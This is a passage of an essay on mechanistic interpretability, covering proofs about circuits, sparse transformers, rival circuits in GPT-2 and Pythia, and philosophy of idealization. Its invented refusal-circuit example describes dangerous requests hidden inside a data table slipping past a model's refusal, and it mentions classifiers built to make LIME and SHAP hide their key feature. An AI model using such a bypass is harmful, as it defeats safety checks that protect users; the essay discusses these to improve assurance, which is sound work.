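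The unexplained parts can do little harm even when the bounds are weaker. The models are still right 99.92 percent of the time, and Gross and colleagues found that deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position hardly changed their accuracy. The bounds fall because a proof has to assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way. Ten errors of 0.1 could add up to 1.0, but if their signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.3. Unless researchers can explain why the errors partly cancel, they have to allow for 1.0. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

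Only a strong bound can therefore show that the remainder has little effect on the model's accuracy. The guarantee concerns accuracy over all inputs, with each equally likely. It does not establish that the researchers' account of every component is correct.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full model. Let f_G(z) be the model's output on input z and f_C(z) the circuit's output when fixed values replace everything outside it. An input-robust circuit satisfies

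‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every z within a small distance of some chosen examples, where δ is the largest difference the researchers will accept. To check this, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. Software for verifying neural networks then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

They applied this to small networks that process images, where the region is a set of slightly altered versions of the example images. The table compares circuits that passed tests on sample inputs with circuits found using proofs. Sizes are average numbers of components.

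| Images | Size, found by sampling | Share that hold throughout the region | Size, found by proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

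All the circuits found by proof hold throughout the region. They are only slightly larger, but the search takes minutes instead of less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also define a patching-robust circuit. Such a circuit, with its input fixed, must stay within δ of the full model when the omitted parts take any values they would have on any input in a chosen region. Only a third of the photograph circuits found with mean ablation passed. For handwritten digits, the circuits found by proof averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. Ordinary ablation had therefore often kept the wrong parts, rather than simply leaving out too much.

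These guarantees also make it safer to grow or shrink a circuit. Adding a component can lower a circuit's ordinary faithfulness score. But if the circuit gives nearly the right output for every possible value of the omitted parts, restoring some of them should do no harm, because their real values are already covered. Hadad and colleagues prove this for circuits that are both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture of the omitted parts' possible values is also possible.

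Under those conditions, once a program has removed all the components it can, one at a time, removing any group of the remaining components would break the guarantee. If the conditions don't hold, the program may keep components that could be removed together. For example, if two components cancel exactly, both look essential because removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both changes nothing.

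Patching robustness comes closer than the other evidence to showing that the remainder is irrelevant. It resembles Strevens's requirement that an idealization misdescribe only what makes no difference, except that it allows a difference of up to δ. But it applies only to the chosen inputs and regions, so a circuit that is robust to slight changes in one photograph may fail on another. Verification software also cannot yet handle the largest models.

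### Training a network with less to leave out

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the test. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

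They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. At any given level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" network that was equally good at predicting code. The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

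Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with mean ablation, using averages over general Python code. This test is stricter than using averages over task prompts, as Wang and colleagues did. Removing the circuits severely reduced the network's performance, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace them. Gao and colleagues still don't consider mean ablation a perfect test of faithfulness.

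Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict a network's mistakes. The network detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If the text becomes twice as long without any new brackets, the average halves. They therefore expected the network to misclassify long nested lists as simple ones, and it did, with nothing ablated. This shows that the rest of the network does not correct the error, which is better evidence that the remainder is unimportant for this task than a high average score would be.

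Sparse networks still have an unexplained remainder. The components in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and attention channels and neurons that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217 edges. Some nodes also take part in several unrelated tasks. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, so Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

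A sparse network serves as an idealization when researchers use it to understand a dense network, which has many connections that the sparse one lacks. When they explain the sparse network for its own sake, its sparsity is just a fact about it. Galileo could ignore resistance because he had reason to think it merely disturbed a simpler motion. Researchers need a comparable reason to think the extra connections in a dense network merely obscure a simpler mechanism.

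One hypothesis that would provide such a reason is that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one by squeezing many concepts into the same neurons. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two kinds of network work alike. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability, and both kinds tend to predict the same words well or poorly, though two networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

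To compare mechanisms directly, researchers trained sparse networks together with "bridges", which translate activations between each sparse network and an existing dense one. In one sparse network, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to resemble that for a single one, then translated the change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The method resembles Luo and Chua's comparisons across domains, in which a mathematical likeness between two systems must be backed by evidence that they behave alike. The experiments provide evidence that the networks share two signals, but do not show that they match completely.

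*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers can describe the role of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers one weight at a time, which is not true of dense models. This difference makes sparse networks easier to explain, but it also means that researchers who use one as a stand-in for a dense network have to confirm each mechanism in the dense network, as Gao and colleagues did for the quotation marks. The dense network's additional connections become part of the unexplained remainder.

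## Can several different partial circuits of one network all be acceptable?

Searches of a single network can return several circuits for the same task that have few parts in common and meet the same criteria equally well. Researchers call this non-identifiability. The circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism, or the network may contain several mechanisms. Some of the circuits may also be wrong in ways that the usual tests can't detect.

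### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained tiny multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. XOR, for example, returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A circuit passed if it gave the right output on every input. The researchers then looked for sets of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations inside each circuit.

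In one network trained on XOR, 85 circuits passed, and each fitted about 536 sets of logic gates on average. The researchers also tried starting from an algorithm and using interventions to look for it in the network. More than one algorithm passed this causal-abstraction test, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the same network.

An invented example shows how one neuron can fit two different gates.

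| A | B | Neuron's activation | Above 0.2? | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | yes | no |

The neuron computes "A or B" if any activation above 0.2 counts as a 1, and "A and not B" if the cutoff is 0.6. Either gate can be part of a correct algorithm for XOR. The first algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while the second checks whether A alone or B alone is 1. The activations don't show which cutoff the rest of the network depends on. One test is to run the network on A = 1, B = 1 and lower the neuron's activation from 0.3 to 0. If nothing later in the network changes, that is evidence against the "A or B" reading.

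In the series "Which Circuit is it?", the blogger unruly abstractions used interventions to choose between subcircuits of a small network trained on XOR. Several subcircuits gave the correct output for all four inputs. Two of them, numbered 34 and 44, also behaved much alike when the inputs were noisy or far larger than usual. Interventions on single neurons favoured 34 only slightly.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in the series, instead treats a subcircuit as one component and the rest of the network as its surroundings. The experiments swap activations between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits got perfect scores for being sufficient and necessary for the right answer. Two other tests measured whether the surroundings could recover the answer without the subcircuit, and whether disturbing the surroundings changed the answer. Only subcircuit 34 came top on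 both, but versions of it with the same neurons and different connections tied on every score.

The result may not hold for other networks. In a second network, trained without noise, one subcircuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on unusually large ones, so which one was better depended on the test.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2 small

Researchers cannot check every possible circuit in a language model, but they can deliberately search for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search program that, after finding one circuit, penalises the next for using the same edges. On Wang and colleagues' name task in GPT-2 small, it found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. With all edges outside the circuit set to zero, each ranked the right name first on all the test prompts. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of those sizes would share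 about 46.

As the program found more circuits, up to 20, the set of edges they all shared kept shrinking. It also found a circuit of three edges. This circuit presumably solves the task differently from Wang and colleagues' procedure, which passes information through several classes of heads in turn and would need more than three edges. For each of these three edges, the program could still find good circuits that lacked it.

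The researchers conclude that the circuits coexist in the normal operation of the model, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. One of their own results makes this doubtful. Removing the first large circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46 percent, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when both are running. The experiment shows that GPT-2 small contains two subgraphs that can each do the task in isolation, but not that the model uses both.

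Alternative circuits may be more common for some prompts than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Different edges, similar behaviour

Some variation between circuits seems to make little difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. The researchers made four versions of the task, each using words from a different frequency range, from rare to common, and a fifth that sampled words at their frequency in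 ordinary text. They ran the search program ACDC on three fresh samples of each version in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits shared an average of 38.5 percent of their combined edges if they were for the same frequency band, and 36.6 percent if they were for different bands. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than from changing the words. The circuits also worked on one another's prompts, averaging 88 percent accuracy on their own band and 86 percent on the others. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance.

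Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that appeared in only one condition by adding those specific to one band to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, so the added edges did not seem specialised. However, these gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuits. The added edges may have included some that other bands also use, which would make the result less surprising.

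The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1 percent on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7 percent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A researcher explaining how the model copies rare words would still have reason to prefer a circuit found on rare words.

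To check their method, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, the method found circuits that differed in both behaviour and structure. Its failure to find such differences in the copying task is therefore some evidence that they are absent, though it might miss specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

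Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, got a much less reassuring result with GPT-2 small on the name task. Mahale searched for circuits using 15,840 combinations of published settings, including different ablations, metrics and size limits, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of its edges. Agreement on which prompts the circuits got right was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

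Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. The most common statement, given for 41 percent of the circuits, was that a distributed mechanism in the early layers was responsible. The second most common, given for 28 percent, was that a sparse mechanism in the late layers was responsible.

But many of these circuits were poor. A third had only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate size did little better than guessing. Much of the conflict also came from differences in size. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73 percent of the time, but pairs with the same number of edges did so only 27 percent of the time. Mahale's results show that reasonable settings can produce contradictory claims, but not that good circuits of GPT-2 small contradict one another. Makou and colleagues'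 circuits, which all came from one search method and passed basic checks, agreed far more often.

### When are two circuits the same?

Whether researchers find one circuit or several also depends on how they compare the circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Four tasks use one rule each and five combine rules, so Sheng and Fu knew which tasks should share parts of a solution.

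They extracted three kinds of subgraph from each model: a compact circuit that preserves the right answer, a wider graph that includes the components around it, and a graph cut down until its error reached a set limit. They then compared an ordinary dense model with one in which training had set 75 percent of the weights to zero.

| What Sheng and Fu compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
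| Top ten attention heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | |
| Top ten attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |

An overlap of 0.666 is equivalent to two lists of ten heads sharing eight. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in the order it had numbered them, so it often picked the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, nearly all the overlap disappeared, although they had not changed the models, graphs or scores.

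This comparison involves two networks, so it is little evidence about whether one network has several circuits. Sheng and Fu also repeated the search on a single network, where groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, that is only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77, so a high overlap can mean almost nothing. Makou and colleagues' results also show that a low overlap can be fairly harmless.

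### What explanatory pluralism permits

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea of a "One True Decomposition", a single right way to divide a network into parts. Biologists explain an organism through its organs, its cells or the molecules in them, and none of these levels is the only correct one. The paper recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims.

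A sparse autoencoder can break the same activations into fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones, depending on the researcher's settings. This is a known difficulty if one set must be the true one. A pluralist can accept both, since broad features may be better for steering a model and narrow ones for diagnosing a particular error.

It is reasonable to accept two circuits of one network when they answer different questions, as Wang and colleagues' 13-head and 26-head circuits can. Weisberg's multiple-models idealization allows incompatible models for a similar reason.

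It is less clear how pluralism would help when researchers offer two circuits of the same size for the same task and purpose, because no trade-off between aims explains why both should stay. Mahale gives a practical case involving the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. If one analyst reports that the early layers make a decision and another reports that the late layers do, appealing to different purposes cannot reconcile the reports, because both have the same purpose.

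Two researchers can find different circuits for the same task and both be right that their circuit can do it by itself. Their claims conflict when each adds that the intact network relies on their circuit and not on the other. A claim to have found the smallest circuit is stronger still. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single example proves that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, but proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out all the smaller ones.

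Pluralists need not accept every rival circuit. Williams and colleagues say that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If two circuits predict different results for an experiment on the intact network, the better one by this standard is the one that predicts the result correctly. Even before anyone has done the experiment, pluralism gives no reason to keep both.

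### The realist and statistical replies

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability research should find it. On this view, if 85 circuits succeed, the tests were too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues, without rejecting realism, that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for making so many comparisons.

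The paper's own position is statistical. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that researchers fit in order to answer questions about the network. They have to specify which questions matter and how often each comes up, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

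where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report the whole set instead of whichever one their program happened to return.

In the XOR network, subcircuits 34 and 44 tie if we ask only about the four ordinary inputs. If we also ask what happens when the rest of the network is disturbed, 34 does better, but versions of 34 with different connections still tie, so the report should include all of them. Asking fewer questions doesn't break ties, because an explanation that answers every question exactly still does so when some are dropped, and other explanations may then tie with it.

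This position is pluralist because researchers can choose what they want to explain. But once they have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation and the error measure, which explanations are best is an objective fact about the network. That fact is still relative to their choices, and someone could choose questions that favour a preferred circuit, so the paper requires researchers to disclose what they chose.

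Preferring simpler explanations does not always settle which circuit to accept either. If a network has two identical neurons and either one is enough for the task, the two single-neuron circuits are equally simple and equally accurate. A realist should not pick one of them, because the network has both. The paper calls such cases overdetermination and distinguishes them from underspecification, in which the data are too weak to show which explanation is right. Researchers can reduce underspecification by considering fewer kinds of explanation, but they need more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination.

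Reporting every tied explanation may not improve anyone's understanding, since no one can take in 85 circuits with hundreds of interpretations each. Reporting what the tied circuits have in common may be more useful. In Makou and colleagues' study, they shared a core of edges that produced nearly all of the behavior. The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* had less in common as their number grew, so they may have no such core.

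### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Researchers may be able to tell whether two explanations are equivalent before they know exactly what either one is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test in which researchers make variants of two models by altering components outside each model's circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. They then compare the variants' internal activations with those of the original models. If a variant is consistently more similar to the model it came from than to the other model, the two models probably work differently, and the test's score, called congruity, is near 0. If neither original model is consistently closer, the two may share a mechanism, and congruity is near 1.

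The researchers tried this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. On Wang and colleagues' name task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits for the task.

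The test compares different models rather than rival circuits in one model. It starts from a circuit, because the researchers have to know which components they can safely alter. With two rival circuits, they could make a set of variants from each and compare the sets. High congruity would suggest that the two circuits describe the same mechanism. If congruity were low, that would show that the circuits differ, but not which one is right.

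### Harmless plurality or ignorance?

Suppose circuits A and B do a task equally well in isolation. Researchers could learn more by comparing them directly within the intact network, removing the parts found only in A, then those found only in B, and finally both sets together.

| Parts removed | Two real routes | Only A in use | Interchangeable details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | Task survives | Task fails | Task survives |
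| Only in B | Task survives | Task survives | Task survives |
| Both sets | Task fails | Task fails | Task survives |

The first column describes overdetermination, in which a complete explanation should include both circuits. In the second, B is a subgraph that could perform the task, but the network doesn't depend on it. In the third, the shared parts perform the task, and either circuit is acceptable if nobody treats its other edges as important. Real results will be less clear-cut, because backup components can hide the effect of a removal and ablation can itself disrupt the network.

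In a similar experiment, Sheng and Fu found a meaningful difference between circuits. In a sparse network, the circuits for proofs that combine rules contained components missing from the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5 percent or higher.

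Researchers also need to check whether the circuits agree on individual prompts, including those that the network gets wrong. Two circuits with the same average accuracy but unrelated mistakes cannot both predict well what the network will do on a particular prompt. Except in the smallest model, Makou and colleagues' circuits matched one another in getting the answer right or wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts.

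Choosing between rival interpretations of one circuit requires an experiment for which they predict different results. If no possible test of the network could distinguish them, the choice is a matter of convenience, like the choice between two notations. But the failure of tests so far to distinguish them is weaker grounds for treating the choice that way. The tied versions of subcircuit 34 passed four tests on four inputs, and according to the series, separating them will probably require a method that examines the network's weights as well as its activations.

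## When is an incomplete circuit an acceptable idealization rather than a misleading explanation?

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled how nitrogen pollution spreads. To reduce computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. The assumption about roads was false, but physicists still use the false assumption that gas molecules do not interact. The Dutch assumption did not last because it put too much blame for the pollution on farms and too little on highways.

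Sullivan (2024) compares these two assumptions in *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealizations from deceptive explanations") to show that an idealization does not fail simply because it is false. A 5-kilometre limit might do no harm in an estimate of how much nitrogen lands beside a motorway, but it distorts the answer in a model that people use to divide responsibility between farms and roads.

### Sullivan's framework

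Sullivan writes about methods for explaining the decisions of AI systems. She proposes evaluating the idealizations in such a method by asking five questions:

1. What is the purpose of the explanation, and what should it be?
2. Which idealization practice does the method follow, such as minimalist idealization, and what justifies that practice here?
3. Which ideals govern the practice? For minimalist idealization, they are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
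4. Which rules turn these ideals into something researchers can test?
5. What do users learn about the explanation and its limits?

An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard on each question and the answers fit together. Sullivan uses counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have reversed a decision, to show how the answers can fail to fit together. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application. The applicant may want advice on what to do differently, and useful advice leaves out anything the applicant can't change, such as gender or race. But gender may have been the main reason for the rejection. Leaving it out is then reasonable in advice but deceptive in an explanation of the decision. Sullivan accepts the omission if the applicant knows that the bank is offering advice rather than its reasons.

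A counterfactual explanation may treat an applicant's income and job history as independent. This can be harmless when the aim is to understand a network that ignores the connection between them, but it can produce bad advice, because changing jobs to earn more also changes a person's job history. Sullivan therefore separates questions about how an explanation represents a network from those about how the network's inputs relate to the world. Circuit researchers mostly ask the first kind.

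The fifth question matters because an explanation that is a successful idealization for an engineer can mislead a loan applicant. Physicists who use the ideal gas law generally know where it is inaccurate, but the applicant usually doesn't know where the explanation is inaccurate.

### Three rules, and the one that a faithfulness score tests

Fleisher argues that LIME, which explains one of a network's decisions with a simple substitute model, is a minimalist idealization. Sullivan replies that he shows only that LIME has the right aims, not that it achieves them. She considers three rules for testing whether it does, based on Strevens's view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained.

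The first rule, which she calls map, requires the two to give the same output on every input x:

b(x) = e(x)

Sullivan cites a comparison in which even the best feature-importance method (LIME is one such method) fell just short of 85 percent agreement. Perfect agreement wouldn't be enough either, since a substitute model can reach the same decisions as the original for different reasons.

The elimination rule concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of features and I is the irrelevant ones, then removing any set Y of features in I should leave the decision unchanged:

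b(X − Y) = b(X)

If an explanation says that only debt mattered to a rejection, the network should still reject the applicant even when it isn't given their age, address or both. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests this rule for feature-importance methods. But other researchers had deliberately built classifiers that made LIME and a similar method, SHAP, hide the most important feature. So an explanation can match most of a network's decisions while omitting what drives them.

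Sullivan's last rule, prob, weakens either of the others by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold t. She thinks this could suit someone debugging a network, but not someone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision. Even a probability of 0.8, she thinks, may be too low to show that an explanation has captured the causes.

Unlike with LIME, the output of a circuit is the output of the network itself after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Comparing this output with the full network's therefore tests both the map (whether the circuit matches the network) and elimination (whether the network can do without the omitted parts). A faithfulness score tests elimination for only one choice of Y, everything outside the circuit. It also checks for a similar average rather than the same output, so it doesn't show how many individual outputs stay the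 same.

The full elimination rule requires far more tests. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between names leaves out 118 attention heads, which form about 3 × 10³⁵ sets to test. Most of these tests would be redundant, but some would expose omitted heads whose effects cancel in the single test. Hadad and colleagues' proofs about small image networks come closer to satisfying the full rule because they cover every value the omitted parts could have for the chosen inputs.

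A faithfulness score doesn't test probability either. A network with no randomness either matches its mean-ablated circuit on a given prompt or doesn't, so the probability has to be the share of prompts in some set on which the two match. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement rates of this kind. Weighting those rates by how often GPT-2 small is right and wrong gives an overall agreement of about 98.8 percent. The circuit would easily pass a 95 percent threshold across all prompts together but fail badly on the prompts that the model gets wrong, where agreement is 15.2 percent.

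None of these rules shows that the network needs the circuit, so researchers also have to test what happens when they remove it.

### One circuit, three purposes

Under Potochnik's test, an idealization is acceptable when its departure from the truth is insignificant, given its role and purpose. The result can depend heavily on the purpose, as an invented example shows.

A language model refuses dangerous requests. Researchers measure this with the logit of a word that begins a refusal minus the logit of a word that begins a helpful answer. The full model averages 5.0, the fully ablated model 0, and the circuit 4.5, so the faithfulness score is 0.9. In the circuit, some attention heads detect a dangerous subject and others respond by raising the logit of the refusal. On any request x, the full model's logit difference is

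m(x) = c(x) + ρ(x)

where c(x) is what the circuit produces by itself and ρ(x) is the rest. The researchers don't know it, but three things lie behind ρ. Many small components together add about 0.5 on every request. A few backup components do nothing unless someone weakens the circuit. And on one dangerous request in 10,000, when the user has hidden the request inside a table of data, another pathway subtracts 8. The logit difference is then 4.5 + 0.5 − 8 = −3, and the model is about 20 times as likely to begin helping as to begin refusing.

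The circuit is an acceptable idealization for understanding a typical refusal. Its false assumption is that the rest of the network sends a constant signal. On typical requests, this assumption changes the logit difference from 5.0 to 4.5, and the model would refuse either way. Researchers should still check that changing the danger signal in the intact model changes its answers, since the explanation depends on the model behaving this way.

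Editing the model is riskier. Suppose it also refuses to say how to kill a frozen process on a computer, with a logit difference of 2.0, of which the circuit supplies 1.5. A developer weakens the danger signal for such questions so that the circuit supplies −2.5. If ρ stayed at 0.5, the total would be −2.0 and the model would answer. But the backup components, which are irrelevant to ordinary refusals, respond to the change and raise ρ to 3.0. The total is then 0.5, so the model still leans towards refusing. The developer can discover this by trying the edit on the intact model, and can check other behaviour for side effects at the same time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists fixing unwanted behaviour at its root cause among the main things that trustworthy interpretability could do.

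The circuit is useless to someone who has to assure the public that the model will never help with a dangerous request, because the false assumption removes the pathway that causes the harm. The faithfulness score doesn't reveal this omission, since the rare cases lower the full model's average by only 0.0008. A test on 1,000 random dangerous requests would include none of these cases about 90 percent of the time, yet a service that receives a million such requests should expect about 100 harmful answers. Adding the many small components to the circuit would raise its faithfulness to almost exactly 1, but it would still lack the harmful pathway.

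| Purpose | What must be true of ρ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a typical refusal | It is small on most requests | It is 0.5, a tenth of the total |
| Edit the behaviour | It stays about the same after the edit | It rises from 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Rule out a harmful answer | It never falls to −4.5 or below on a dangerous request | It falls to −7.5 on one in 10,000 |

Researchers can sometimes be sure how a model will behave without a complete explanation. If they could prove that, on every dangerous request, the circuit supplies at least 4.5 and ρ stays above −4.5, the model would always favour the refusal, whatever the omitted parts were doing. They can't prove this in this example because the two bounds don't both hold.

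### Conditions for accepting a circuit

The arguments and examples support five conditions:

1. Researchers state which behaviour, which inputs and which purpose the circuit is for.
2. They measure the remainder, including how it varies between inputs.
3. The circuit neglects no difference-maker that matters for that purpose.
4. It correctly predicts the results of interventions on the intact network.
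5. Researchers claim no more than their tests support.

Nobody can judge whether an omission is serious unless the explanation states its scope. A pathway that affects only unusual refusals is negligible in an explanation of typical ones, but omitting it would undermine a guarantee about all refusals.

Judging an incomplete circuit takes more than one average score, because the effects of omitted parts can cancel out and rare failures barely change the average. Geng and colleagues also found that the worse of two circuits sometimes gets the better score. It helps to report the spread of errors across prompts, the results on prompts the model gets wrong, and the results under another ablation.

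The circuit is tested in an altered network, so predictions have to be about the intact one. Suppose the researchers predict that strengthening the danger signal will make the model refuse a harmless question. If it does so with the rest of the network running, the pattern exists outside the ablation experiment. The intervention should also resemble the intended use because, with backup components present, a circuit that predicts the effect of strengthening a signal may fail to predict the effect of weakening it.

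The last condition corresponds to Sullivan's question about what users learn. "This is how the model decides to refuse" is a much stronger claim than "This circuit produces 90 percent of the average logit difference on these prompts under mean ablation." A regulator who reads only the stronger claim cannot know that the model handles one request in 10,000 differently.

Strevens would tighten the third condition. On his view, an explanation may not misdescribe any difference-maker for the stated fact, whatever the researcher's interests. If the fact is that the average logit difference is 5.0, the small components that add 0.5 make a difference, so a circuit that omits them is unacceptable. The same components make no difference to whether the model refuses a typical request, because 4.5 is enough for refusal. Researchers would therefore have to state how precisely they mean to explain the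 behaviour, which makes the first condition stricter too.

Potochnik would relax the third condition, because she allows a model to neglect a difference-maker that has not swamped the pattern of interest. She could accept the circuit as an explanation of the 5.0 itself, if the researchers are interested in the danger signal's role. This also relaxes the second condition, because they would need to know only that the remainder had not swamped the pattern. She gives no numerical threshold for swamping. For a choice between two answers, one natural reading is that the remainder swamps the circuit when it reverses the answer. By that standard, the remainder swamps the circuit only on the hidden requests.

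*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes a third criterion from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it wouldn't make much difference to the predicted value of the effect. This is close to what a faithfulness score measures, and it has the same weakness when researchers apply it only to an average. If they applied it to each request separately, they would classify the refusal circuit's assumption as harmless on almost all requests but harmful on the hidden ones.

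Neither Strevens nor Potochnik gives a reason to drop the fourth condition. Potochnik requires the phenomenon to follow the causal pattern, and Strevens requires the factors in the explanation to be difference-makers. Interventions are the best evidence that an explanation meets either requirement.

### Can an appeal to purpose excuse any failure?

If acceptability depends on purpose, a researcher whose circuit fails can try to choose another purpose. For example, when someone discovers the hidden requests, the researchers who found the refusal circuit can say they only meant to describe typical cases. Morgan raised the same worry about optimality models in biology.

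But changing the purpose also changes the claim. If a company had cited the circuit as evidence that its model could never help a poisoner, it couldn't defend that evidence by pointing out that the circuit describes typical refusals without conceding that the evidence was no good. The circuit might still be an adequate account of those refusals.

A researcher's purpose doesn't make a false pattern true. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik denies that every assumption in an explanation has to be true or approximately true, but insists that explanations still need to meet some requirement of accuracy. Researchers can choose to study the danger signal, but their choice doesn't determine whether the model's refusals depend on it, and an intervention can show that they don't.

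A subtler abuse is to define a circuit's scope as the prompts where it works, which would make any circuit look excellent. To prevent this, researchers have to describe the scope without mentioning the circuit's performance, preferably before they test it. "Prompts that GPT-2 small gets right" meets this requirement because it refers only to the full model, but nobody can tell whether a new prompt is in scope without first running the model. For the refusal circuit, "requests written as ordinary sentences" would be more useful, since anyone can check it by reading the request.

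Sullivan notes that explanations like LIME's distort a network's general behaviour to focus on a single case, whereas idealizations in the natural sciences often do the reverse. She says this might be a new idealization practice, but warns against counting a method as successful just because someone declares that it belongs to one. Its defenders have to show why the practice is legitimate. The same would apply to defenders of a special standard for circuits that all existing circuits happened to meet.

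She asks what the purpose of an explanation should be as well as what it is. RIVM's modellers had a reason to save computing time, but that did not settle whether their model was fit for assigning blame. An explanation should be judged by how people use it. If a company uses a circuit in a safety case, the circuit has to meet the standard for assurance, even if the researchers who found it were only curious about refusals.

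### How can anyone know that an unexplained remainder is irrelevant?

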